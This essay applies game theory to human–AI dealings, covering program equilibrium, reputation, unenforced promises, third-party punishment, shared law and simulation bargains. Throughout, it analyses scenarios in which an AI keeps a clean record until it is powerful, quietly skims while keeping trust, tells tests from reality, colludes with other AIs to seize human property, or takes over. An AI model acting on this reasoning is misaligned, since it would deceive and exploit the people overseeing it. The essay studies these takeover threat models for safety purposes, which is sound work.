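If two players could read each other's decision-making completely, they could cooperate even if they never met again. Researchers have studied this with games in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for these games in 2004, though others had studied them earlier. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

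The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 30. If only one does, the other faces defection and gets at most 17. Cooperation doesn't depend on future rounds, because the response to a breach comes in the same round. But the programs must match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, whose code would naturally differ because the funds support different causes.

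More robust programs respond to what the other program will do instead of how it is written. Some cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Another cooperates without simulating its opponent 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates it and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each level. The chain lasts about 100 levels on average and always ends in cooperation. With the usual payoffs, a program that always defects would average 17.2 against this one (37 in 1 per cent of games and 17 in the rest), compared with 30 for cooperating.

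This last program relies on the simulated program being unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, the simulated program could cooperate there and defect in the real game. AI testing needs the same condition.

Players who can read each other's code could reach many different terms, because a folk theorem also holds for program equilibrium. Two programs could read each other perfectly and still agree on terms that leave one of them with little more than its minmax payoff.

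### When only one side can read the other

Two AIs might one day be able to inspect each other in this way, but an AI can't read a person, and humans can't read an AI very well either. They can look up every number inside a neural network and still be unable to work out from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. But they can run copies of it and watch what they do, which an AI can't do with a person.

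In the prisoner's dilemma, this one-way view doesn't produce cooperation. Suppose Row can read Column's program, but Column's program can't read Row. Row earns more by defecting whatever the program does, and the program can't make its move depend on Row's. Whoever wrote Column's program can foresee that Row will defect and will make the program defect too, so both get 17.

One-way inspection can help when the side doing the inspecting has nothing to gain by cheating. Suppose humans and an AI play the unequal game only once, and humans can read the AI's program before deciding whether to produce. If the program trades, they produce and the AI gets 6. If it seizes, they withhold and the AI gets 3. An AI choosing between these two programs will therefore choose the one that trades, even without later rounds.

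But the AI could also choose a program that acts at random. If the program seizes with a probability just below 3/4, humans who produce still average slightly more than the 1 they get by withholding, so they produce, and the AI averages nearly 7.5. These are the worst terms the folk theorem allowed humans in the repeated version of this game, but here the AI gets them in a single round without threatening anyone. Humans can see that the program won't give them better terms, so their best reply is to produce. If the AI could read humans equally well, humans could commit to withholding from any program that might seize, and the AI would do best to trade every time.

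## What a reputation is worth to the agent that holds it

People who can't read an AI's program have to judge the AI by its record. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as other players' beliefs about its unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what it will do. The unknown characteristic might be what the player wants, how patient it is, or a rule it follows whatever happens. Game theorists call each possibility a type.

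A reputation matters only while others are unsure what kind of player they are dealing with. A trigger strategy works without that uncertainty because it responds to a known breach. Two players using grim trigger may know everything about each other from the start, and when one defects, the other retaliates without having learned anything new about the defector's character.

Honour is keeping a promise when nothing enforces it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because regular customers would notice being short-changed is protecting a reputation. One who also gives correct change to a confused tourist who will never come back has honour. Both treat regular customers the same, so those customers can't tell from their own experience which kind of shopkeeper they have.

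### A chain that might enjoy fighting

Selten's chain-store paradox arises because rivals are certain that the chain would rather share a market than fight over it. Milgrom and Roberts point out that this certainty is strange, because even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to share. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the chain's preference removes the paradox.

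Suppose a chain has shops in twenty towns, and one possible rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. The chain earns 2 in a town where the rival stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. A rival gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 from a shared market and −0.5 from a price war, so it opens only if it thinks the chain is at least 50 per cent likely to share. Rivals see what happened in earlier towns. They think there is one chance in ten that the chain is tough, meaning it enjoys price wars and always fights. In fact it is an ordinary chain that loses money by fighting.

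If the chain shared the first market, it would reveal that it was ordinary. Every later rival would then open, and the chain would earn nothing more. Fighting costs it 1 and protects an income of 2 in most of the later towns, so even an ordinary chain would fight. The rivals can work this out, so they stay away, and the chain earns 34 from the first seventeen towns without a price war. If the rivals had been certain that it was ordinary, it would have earned nothing.

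The effect fades as the end approaches, because the chain has fewer towns left to protect.

| Towns left, counting this one | Rivals' belief that the chain is tough | Chance that it would fight | Does the rival open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | No |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | No |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| 2, if the chain has just fought a rival | 25% | 50% | Half the time |
| 1, if the chain has fought the last two rivals | 50% | 50% | Half the time |

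With three towns left, an ordinary chain fights one time in three. If it always fought there, the next rival would learn nothing from a fight and would open anyway. If it always shared, a fight would prove that the chain was tough, and fighting would be well worth the cost. In the last town, an ordinary chain always shares.

Very little doubt is enough for this result. A rival opens only if it expects at most an even chance of a fight, so a fight at least doubles the belief that the chain is tough. A belief of 10 per cent can double only three times without passing 100 per cent. Kreps and Wilson note that, with these payoffs, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain. The number of towns at risk depends on the size of the doubt and is the same whether the chain has twenty towns or a thousand.

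The rivals learn nothing from the seventeen quiet towns, since the towns would have been quiet whether the chain was tough or ordinary. The clean record of an AI that is waiting to become superior is uninformative for the same reason.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions about a chain store that is certain to lose money by fighting, but whose rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They find that a reputation is worth more when its holder expects more later dealings and discounts them less. They also mention government inquiries in the United States and Britain which found that shipping lines had sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they say it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter others.

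### What a patient player can secure

In the chain-store example, the outcome depends on which types the rivals think possible. A small chance that the chain always shares would not change it. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a result that depends much less on these beliefs.

A patient player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and cares only about that round but knows what the patient player did before. The patient player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to publicly. If the opponents assign a positive probability, however small, to its being a type that always takes this action, then in every Nash equilibrium a patient enough player gets an average payoff close to what the commitment would have earned it.

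Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), contain a short proof that also shows how fast a reputation grows. The unequal game between humans and an AI can illustrate it if the AI faces a new group of people each round. If the AI trades, it gets 6 when people produce and 2 when they withhold. If it seizes, it gets 8 when they produce and 3 when they withhold. People produce if they think the AI is at least 25 per cent likely to trade, so an AI that could commit to always trading would get 6 a round.

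Say that people think there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI always trades. Now let the AI trade in every round. People withhold only when they think a trade is less than 25 per cent likely, and seeing the AI trade in such a round multiplies their belief in the always-trading type by more than four. Starting from 1 per cent, this can happen at most three times. In the worst case the AI gets 2 in each of the first three rounds and 6 from then on, for an average of

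2 + 4δ³

or about 5.4 at δ = 0.95 and 5.9 at δ = 0.99. If people started with a belief of one in a million, they could withhold in at most nine rounds, and the average at δ = 0.99 would still be about 5.7. Since the AI can always choose to trade every time, no equilibrium can give it less.

This result rules out many equilibria that the folk theorem allowed, including those in which the AI averaged barely more than 3. But it guarantees only the AI's payoff, not the human's. Wolitzky points out that the patient player need not always take its Stackelberg action in equilibrium, and *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) studies how often it does.

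The result also extends to commitments that involve chance. If people think the AI may be committed to seizing at random in 70 per cent of rounds, they still have a reason to produce, and a patient AI can secure nearly 7.4. A reputation for being just fair enough to keep people producing is worth more to the AI than a reputation for complete fairness.

All this assumes that the game lasts long enough for the AI to convince people. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies games in which the players' moves can end play for good, as when a chain store may go out of business after sharing a market. In such games, a reputation can be worthless even to a very patient player whose every move is visible. In the unequal game, if people who distrusted the AI had an even chance of switching it off in each round, it would survive three rounds of distrust only one time in eight. Luo finds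 that the patient player can secure its commitment payoff if the game is likely enough to continue and opponents who hold the same belief about the player always act in the same way.

### Who the patient player is

An AI that deals briefly with each of millions of people fits the role of the patient player. But if each copy of the AI cares only about finishing its own task, no copy has a stake in later interactions. The patient player may then be the company that sells the AI, and the company's interest in a good reputation may differ from the AI's.

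People could also be the patient side, with a government or company trying to build a reputation among a long series of short-lived AI agents. In the unequal game this would not help, because an AI that plays only once does better by seizing, no matter what people do. A reputation would help people if they acted after the AI, as the chain acts after its rival. For example, an AI might do a job for a developer it will never deal with again if it believes that the developer always pays afterwards.

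For that to work, the AI has to know the developer's record, and the record has to be good. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that in mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to people who promised it $2,000. Some people treated such promises as an ordinary technique and did not intend to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't make AIs promises they don't mean to keep.

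Levine and Fudenberg's result can fail if both sides are patient. Wolitzky explains that patient people look beyond the next round, so they might suspect that the AI will trade only until they start to rely on it and will then hold them to their minmax payoff. If so, they keep withholding, and no number of honest trades can change their minds, because the AI made all of those trades before they relied on it. Wolitzky also describes a result by Cripps and Thomas for a game in which both players get 1 if they make the same particular choice, and 0 otherwise. Even though each player may be a type that always makes that choice, both players' average payoffs are close to 0 in some equilibria.

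People may also be unsure how patient the AI is. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which neither player knows the other's discount factor. Each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. A player cooperates only if it is patient enough itself and thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate too. With the payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, that likelihood must be at least

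17(1 − δ) / (10 + 3δ)

which is about 27 per cent for a player with a δ of 0.8 and 7 per cent at 0.95. Patient players can take a chance on a doubtful partner because they gain more if cooperation lasts.

### A reputation for harshness

The chain's reputation was for starting price wars, and an AI could likewise profit from a reputation for attacking anyone who resisted it.

Against a patient opponent, a harsh reputation may be easier to establish than a kind one. If people get no more than their minmax payoff from an AI, Wolitzky's account implies that they have nothing to lose if its behaviour changes, so they may as well go along with the AI. People who are doing well have more to lose if the AI turns out to be pretending to be kind.

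*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a seminar abstract from the business school CEIBS, summarises earlier work on a dominant player facing a single opponent. If the dominant player is patient enough, it can exploit the opponent's uncertainty to get almost the best payoff that still leaves the opponent its minmax. In the unequal game, that would be nearly 7.5 for the AI and just over 1 for humans. The seminar's own finding is that several long-lived opponents can severely limit this power. This result is about firms sharing a market, but it suggests that several independent governments might resist an AI's reputation better than a single world authority would. A joint refusal to supply the AI, however, would be more effective if governments were united.

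Humans could use the same method. A government that shut down a misbehaving AI at a loss to itself might convince other AIs that it would always do so, and recover the loss by preventing later breaches.

But if both sides try to look tough, neither can easily back down. Kreps and Wilson extended their model to a chain that meets the same rival repeatedly, where each thinks the other might be tough. A player who gives in even once reveals that it is ordinary and does badly in every remaining round, so in each round an ordinary player keeps fighting with high probability. Both can expect to lose money for a while before one gives in, and if both really are tough, neither ever does.

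### Why reputations fade

When people see an AI's conduct only through noisy signals, its reputation for good behaviour tends not to last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under such monitoring a player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if its type were known. In the unequal game, trading is never the AI's best move in a single round, so a reputation for trading would eventually disappear.

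An AI can lose its good reputation because the reputation becomes so good. Suppose the AI can skim a little from each trade. People hear an alarm in half the rounds in which it skims and in 10 per cent of those in which it doesn't. They think it either never skims or always does. If they are 50 per cent sure that it never skims, one alarm cuts their confidence to 17 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure, one alarm cuts it only to 95 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent they barely react. An AI with a long clean record can therefore skim now and then while losing almost no trust. But it keeps doing so, and the alarms eventually add up until people know what kind of AI they have.

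Cripps and colleagues stress that this result depends on noise. If people saw every move, a single breach would prove that the AI was not the trustworthy type, and fear of this could lead the AI to protect its reputation forever.

Cripps and colleagues' result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's, which concerns average payoffs counted from the start of the game. At δ = 0.99, the first 300 rounds carry about 95 per cent of the weight in the AI's average payoff, so it loses little if its reputation collapses after that. The people who meet it in round 301 may lose much more, and Cripps and colleagues remark that short-lived players may care when their turn comes.

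A reputation can last if something keeps renewing people's doubts. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the player's type has a small constant chance of changing, so people never become so sure of it that they ignore bad signs. Developers often replace their AI models, which might have this effect. Short memories can instead produce cycles. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, people know only what happened in a limited number of recent rounds. Their trust grows as the record stays clean, and once every round they can see is clean, the player exploits them and starts rebuilding its reputation.

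### Promises that nothing enforces

An AI that keeps promises only to protect its reputation has no reason to keep them once nobody's opinion can affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a hypothetical bargain. A reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and an AI that a more careful laboratory has already built. The laboratory's AI asks to become superintelligent first, and promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Both sides would gain if it kept its word, but once it was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

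Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI would keep the promise out of honour. They explain human honour as a shortcut. A reputation for keeping promises benefits people who deal with one another repeatedly, but a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at stake. An AI's training works differently, so they think it is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists drove Native Americans off land that treaties had guaranteed them, once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that many rulers in history did generously reward their foreign supporters.

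They expect that weaker AIs may well keep their promises, particularly if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. But they compare a weak AI's promise to one made at age four, which few adults would feel bound to keep. This is also a problem for reputation models, most of which assume that a player's type stays the same. If an AI's character changes as it becomes more capable, its good record is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

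One reply is that an AI may do better with a fixed habit of keeping promises than by working out each case. Suppose it makes 1,000 promises and could gain 5 by breaking each of ten of them, or 50 in total. If checking whether a promise is worth breaking lowers its payoff by 0.1, checking them all lowers it by 100, so the AI does better by keeping every promise without checking. Developers can also train for honesty deliberately, which evolution could not do. AIs would therefore plausibly keep everyday promises. But a promise worth 5,000 to break is well worth checking, and checking takes less effort as an AI becomes more capable. The habit would have to hold even when the AI had the most to gain by breaking it, and developers can only rehearse that case in tests that the AI might recognise.

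Another reply is that a predictable agent gets better terms, because others will make deals with it that they would refuse a likely cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in principle, and helped develop the idea through work on programs that read each other. They compare people dealing with an AI to someone buying a used car from salesmen who know more about cars. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, the buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80 per cent likely to work. An honest salesman loses the sale if the buyer can't tell him apart from the others.

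How well people would need to judge an AI depends on how much the promise costs it. Suppose that people let an AI grow with probability k if it would keep its promise and with probability d if it would break it, and that keeping the promise costs a share c of what the AI gains. An AI does better by being the kind that keeps its word if

k(1 − c) ≥ d

If keeping the promise takes a tenth of the gains and people accept 90 per cent of honest AIs, an AI does at least as well by being honest as long as people accept no more than 81 per cent of dishonest ones. So people wouldn't have to be very good judges. But if people accepted dishonest AIs as often as honest ones, honesty would leave an AI worse off whenever keeping the promise reduced its gains.

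Yudkowsky and Soares think people are in that second position. An AI could offer them tools for examining its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. A less intelligent AI might make a sincere promise and be wrong about what it would want later. People would have to predict how the AI would decide after it became far more intelligent, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider much harder than finding out whether it means what it says now.

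## Whether other powerful agents would punish the mistreatment of humans

An AI that people can't punish may still have to deal with other agents that can punish it. Suppose several superintelligent AIs share the Earth, and one of them breaks its promises to humans. The others might conclude that it would cheat them too, and stop trading with it. If it would lose more from this than it gained by breaking its promises, it would do better to keep them.

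Economists use the term community enforcement for punishment by third parties. It can protect humans only if the other AIs learn what happened, take it as a sign of how the offender would treat them, and gain by acting on it. Suppose an AI would gain 5 by seizing what humans own and lose 20 if the other AIs shunned it. If each condition independently has a 60 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 22 per cent, and the expected loss is 4.3, which is less than the gain. At 80 per cent each, the expected loss is about 10 and the AI leaves humans alone.

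### How strangers can enforce a norm

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori studied large groups whose members meet a new partner in every round. In one version, players know nothing about a partner's past. They cooperate until someone defects against them, and from then on they defect against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until cooperation collapses, and the original defector suffers with everyone else.

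The punishment spreads slowly, taking about nine rounds to reach nearly everyone in a group of 100. With the usual payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, deterring the first defection then requires a δ of about 0.84, compared with 0.35 for two players who always meet each other. Kandori also had to assume that being cheated causes a large loss, since otherwise victims might prefer to accept the loss rather than help destroy the cooperation they depend on.

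This mechanism would do little for humans. It punishes an offender through how its victims then treat others, so humans cheated by an AI would have to cause problems for other AIs, which they could not do if they were dead.

In Kandori's other version, players carry labels that their partners can see. Anyone who cheats an innocent player is labeled guilty for a set number of rounds. Everybody defects against guilty players, and doing so doesn't make a player guilty. Partners need to know only each other's current labels, so cooperation can survive even in a very large group. But somebody has to keep the labels accurate, and the rule for assigning them determines which players are protected. AIs could cooperate with each other just as well under a rule that left an AI innocent after it had cheated a human.

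Indirect reciprocity is a related idea from biology, in which people help those who have helped others. In the model that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, each player has a score that goes up after helping someone and down after refusing. Helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the receiver, and a player knows a stranger's record with probability q. Suppose everyone helps except when they know that the other never helps. A player who gives and receives help equally often gets b − c from each pair of encounters. One who never helps still gets help from people who don't know it, which is worth (1 − q)b. Helping is therefore better if

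q > c / b

If a favour costs 2 and is worth 10, players need to know a stranger's record more than one time in five.

Two years later, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested the idea by giving students repeated chances to donate money to one another in a game where nobody could repay a donor directly. The students gave more often to those who had given to others. People therefore judge strangers by their conduct towards third parties, at least when everyone is in the same position.

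Under simple scoring, a player who refuses to help a selfish one loses points, so an AI that stopped trading with an abuser of humans would look like a bad trading partner itself. Later models avoid this problem by excusing refusals to help players with bad records, but players then need to know why someone refused, not only that they did.

Indirect reciprocity also works because everyone both gives and receives. An AI that helped humans would lose c each time and, if humans had little to offer, would seldom get b in return. A group of AIs that tracked only favours among themselves would do better.

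### Whether ruthlessness towards the weak is a warning to equals

Humans would benefit only if other AIs took a breach of faith with humans as a warning that they might be cheated too. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps its deals with those who can tell dealkeepers from dealbreakers, like a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with customers who look gullible. A mechanic who knew this could see him cheat ten customers and still buy a car from him, and other AIs could likewise keep dealing with an AI that had cheated humans.

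How much other AIs would learn therefore depends on what they already think. Suppose they think an AI might keep its word to everyone, keep its word only to its equals, or be willing to cheat anyone. Seeing it cheat humans would rule out only the first possibility. The starting beliefs below are invented.

| Keeps faith with everyone | Only with equals | Cheats anyone | Belief that it cheats anyone, after it cheats humans |
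|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 82% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 11% |

The news is alarming in the top row, because most AIs that are honest with equals are honest with humans too, but it hardly matters in the bottom row. AIs able to read one another's programs would not need this evidence, since they could see directly how the offender would treat them.

Powerful human states have often drawn the same distinction. European investors showed little sign of reacting when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other nations in the 1830s, and they went on buying American bonds. But when several American states stopped paying interest on their bonds in the early 1840s, Europeans refused to lend even to the federal government, which had not defaulted. Yudkowsky and Soares add that although nearly all cultures have promises, not all of them expect people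 to keep promises to foreigners or strangers.

Sometimes the treatment of a weak party alarms stronger ones. Hitler assured Britain in 1938 that he wanted no more territory in Europe, but in March 1939 he occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within weeks Britain guaranteed Poland's independence. But Hitler had also broken his word to Britain, and Czechoslovakia was a European state like those that feared being next. A few cases can't settle the question, but these suggest that observers become alarmed when the victim resembles them or when the offender has also lied to them.

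An AI that expected to fall behind would be more like the mistreated humans. If it thought a rival would soon have as much power over it as the rival had over humans, the rival's treatment of humans would be good evidence of how the rival would treat the AI. Such an AI would have more reason for alarm than one that was keeping pace, but less power to respond. Its best chance would be to join other AIs in the same position while they could still resist.

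### A law that AIs need too

AIs might also protect humans because they rely on a law that covers humans, without judging anyone's character. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether robots and people share a law that both accept. He compares a world of vastly more capable robots to a country where someone plans to retire. Retirees may have no skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

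Under this argument, an AI would leave humans' property alone even if humans weren't useful, because it would want other AIs to leave its own property alone.

Many of Hanson's readers replied that the robots might exterminate people. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson responds by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. They could probably do it if they all agreed, but next week someone might come for the blond people, some of whom are short, and some short people's best friends are tall. Hanson makes the same point about retirees, whom everyone else could rob today. Organising the robbery would take a lot of effort, and doing it once would make the next one easier, so each robber would have more to fear afterwards. Retirees also have ties throughout society, so they would hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and perhaps suggest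 robbing someone else.

Even a small risk of later losing its own property could deter an AI from joining a seizure of human property. Suppose each AI owns property worth 1,000 to it and would get 5 as its share of what humans own. Joining the seizure isn't worthwhile if it raises the AI's risk of later losing everything by more than half a percentage point. The less humans own compared with the AIs, the smaller the risk needed to protect them. Early on, when humans still own most of the world, an AI's share might be worth 500, and the risk would have to rise by 50 percentage points to deter it.

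*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, explains in more detail why such a law might hold. A very large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then win over a majority, measured by power, before somebody reports the plot. Each new recruit makes exposure more likely, and the majority may punish even those who knew about the plot and kept quiet. This mechanism doesn't depend on human feelings, so it could also restrain AIs that lack them.

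The essay concedes that compassion may be much of the reason retirees are safe today, which would make their safety poor evidence about AIs. A better test is how societies treat people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The essay tentatively concludes, without extensive research, that the law still protects them a good deal.

The gap in power between AIs and humans matters less for this argument than the number of powerful AIs. Any plot needs a great many members if millions of AIs hold power, but three AIs that hold half of it can collude much more easily. The law can't restrain an AI stronger than all the others combined.

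### Drawing the line at humans

The fear of being robbed next depends on not knowing where the robbery will stop. If the targets are tall people, those of middling height have reason to worry, because nobody can say exactly who counts as tall. Humans and AIs are much easier to tell apart. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that a sharp boundary helps the plotters in two ways. Everyone can guess which side the others will take, so the plot needs less secret recruiting, and the boundary offers a natural place to stop. If each AI thought that robbing humans raised its own risk of being robbed by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would gain 5 from the robbery and expect to lose 1.

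Laws have long excluded whole classes in this way. Orangutans can't own land, and clearing their forest doesn't make other landowners feel less secure. Courts in the American slave states enforced property and contracts among white citizens for generations while denying both to enslaved people. Many northerners who cared little about enslaved people did come to fear that slaveholders would use their influence over the federal government to take away northerners' own rights, but slavery lasted until a civil war ended it.

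Hanson's remedy is to prevent a clear line from forming between humans and machines. In a 1994 essay about uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, he wanted them to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought it especially unwise to tax them heavily or treat them as property, because violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves have often rebelled. *Chalmers Reply #2*, a comment on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on superintelligence, proposes making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent than other distinctions. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures than facing a single kind of machine, and that giving the two sides separate laws would be a terrible start.

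Present law already separates humans from AIs by treating AIs as property, and the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would weaken that distinction somewhat. But AIs could draw a different line, for example by excluding everyone who thinks below a certain speed, and having many human–robot mixtures in the world would do little to protect humans from that.

AIs that could read one another's programs might not need an obvious line. They could agree to seize human property once, and each could check that the others would never seize anything from a fellow AI, so none would fear the precedent. They could also recruit fellow plotters more easily, because each could confirm in advance that the next wouldn't report it. So the shared law would protect humans best while there were many powerful AIs that couldn't fully trust one another, and humans can't do much to preserve that condition.

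### Judges beyond the Earth

If one AI defeated or absorbed all its rivals, no powerful agent would be left on Earth to punish it for mistreating humans. It might still expect to meet a stronger AI one day, perhaps one built by another civilization. If it expected that AI to spare only those who had spared the weak, it would have a reason to treat humans well.

The stronger AI would need its own reason to follow the rule, such as the fear of meeting something stronger still. If one AI knew that it was the strongest anywhere, it could ignore the rule. The second strongest could foresee this and ignore the rule too, and so on down the ranking, just as cooperation unravels from a known last round. The rule could survive only if no AI could be certain that nothing stronger existed. This may well be true, because the universe is large and an AI can't search all of it.

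In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences prevail at the largest scale of existence. The host might be a group of very advanced civilizations or superintelligent AIs, a god, or someone running a simulation in which humans live. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several unrelated ways one could exist. For example, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilizations, and other universes might contain them too.

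Members of the host may have agreed on norms, as countries have. Bostrom suggests they could influence even places they can't reach. If they can predict how an AI in such a place will behave, they can use that prediction to decide how much to do of what it wants in the places they control. An AI that understands this has a reason to behave as they wish. He thinks a superintelligence would be better than people at working out the norms and the reasons to comply with them. Where those reasons are self-interested, he expects superintelligences to comply.

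None of this protects humans unless the host's norms do. Bostrom doesn't claim to know those norms, but he mentions several ways the host might weigh competing interests, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of usable energy. If votes went by energy, an AI that took over the solar system would far outvote humanity. He thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about whether it cooperates and is easy to satisfy. In one case he considers, failed attempts at alignment tend to produce AIs with the same goal everywhere, and most members of the host are such AIs. The host might then prefer that humans fail at alignment too.

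*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that Bostrom's idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligent AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether minds with separate origins would come to think alike. The link between mistreating humans and suffering for it is also weak here, because a distant civilization would have to predict how an AI it had never met treated a species it had never met, and then care enough to use resources to respond.

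### Ten planets for one

People who care about humans might reward an AI for sparing humans simply because they want humans to live. They would not need to infer anything about their own safety from how the AI treated humans. Matolcsi (2024) bases a proposal on this motive in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi traces the general idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007.

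Suppose a civilization like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and spreads across much of the universe. It then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build AGI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If the AI in a simulation leaves people free on Earth and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

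A real AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing the Earth loses it one planet when the world is real and gains it ten when the world is a simulation of this kind. If p is the probability of the simulation, sparing people is better when

10p > 1 − p

and so if p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to bind itself early, because it will grow more confident that its world is real as it spreads to the stars. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would care much more about being switched off than about losing one planet, so Matolcsi thinks simulators could ask it for much more, such as handing power to a successor that shared human goals.

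Nate Soares argued in 2022 that such considerations would not save humanity. He doubted that simulators would have any particular reason to reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that the successful descendants of people like us would be among those most likely to simulate present-day Earth, and that they would have such a reason. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and take the possibility seriously.

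Soares also objected that survivors would not know what to offer, because an AI in another world might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips. Simulators could learn what the AI wanted by watching it, but it might want something they couldn't decently give it. Matolcsi accepts that a deal might then be impossible, and that some AIs may refuse to give up a planet they can see for the sake of simulators they can't see.

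### How small a share would be enough

Earth is a minute part of what a spacefaring AI could reach, but leaving people alive might also delay the AI's expansion. The fastest way to start might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. An AI that could build its factories on Mars, or that wanted time to think before launching anything, might lose less.

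Even so small a loss needs someone to make up for it. Let w be the chance that humans keep control, C the share of the universe that an AI gives up by sparing them in worlds where it wins, and R the share that human survivors pay in worlds where they win. If both sides could reach about the same amount and the AI values every part of it equally, the AI does at least as well by sparing people if

wR ≥ (1 − w)C

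With C at one part in 100 million:

| Chance that humans keep control (w) | Share the survivors must pay (R) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 11 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Nearly everything |

Matolcsi thinks people alive now could easily raise one part in 10 million, which would be enough if w were at least 9 per cent. Soares thinks w may be far too small because the outcome may already be nearly certain. If humans are 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, survivors who gave up everything they had would struggle to get the others a single star. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is that of a civilization broadly like ours succeeding from a starting point perhaps 200 years ago, not the chance from today's position.

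Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether survivors would give up any resources. Soares suspects that they would rather spend them on good lives of their own. Matolcsi replies that a small minority could supply enough, and that many people would clearly give up a few planets to save an Earth. He wants to commit now because he worries that once he and his friends are safe, he will find reasons not to follow through.

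Commenters on the post doubted that such a commitment could bind anyone. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all their adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. His critic replied that even this could matter to people who valued every additional galaxy as much as the last. Another commenter thought the deal could still work despite such doubts. An AI that put the chance of the commitment being kept at one half would still accept an offer of ten planets if it were at least one-sixth sure that it was in a simulation run by humanity's descendants.

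An AI that won could run simulations too. One commenter suggested that it might create large numbers of them, just good enough to fool young AIs, so that an AI in the position it started from would think human simulators unlikely and pursue its goals. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than humans would. The same commenter doubted that the number of simulations would matter, because an AI that reasoned well would consider only how likely humans were to win and how much they would offer. On that view, humans can expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning, which might keep them alive for a billion years or only one.

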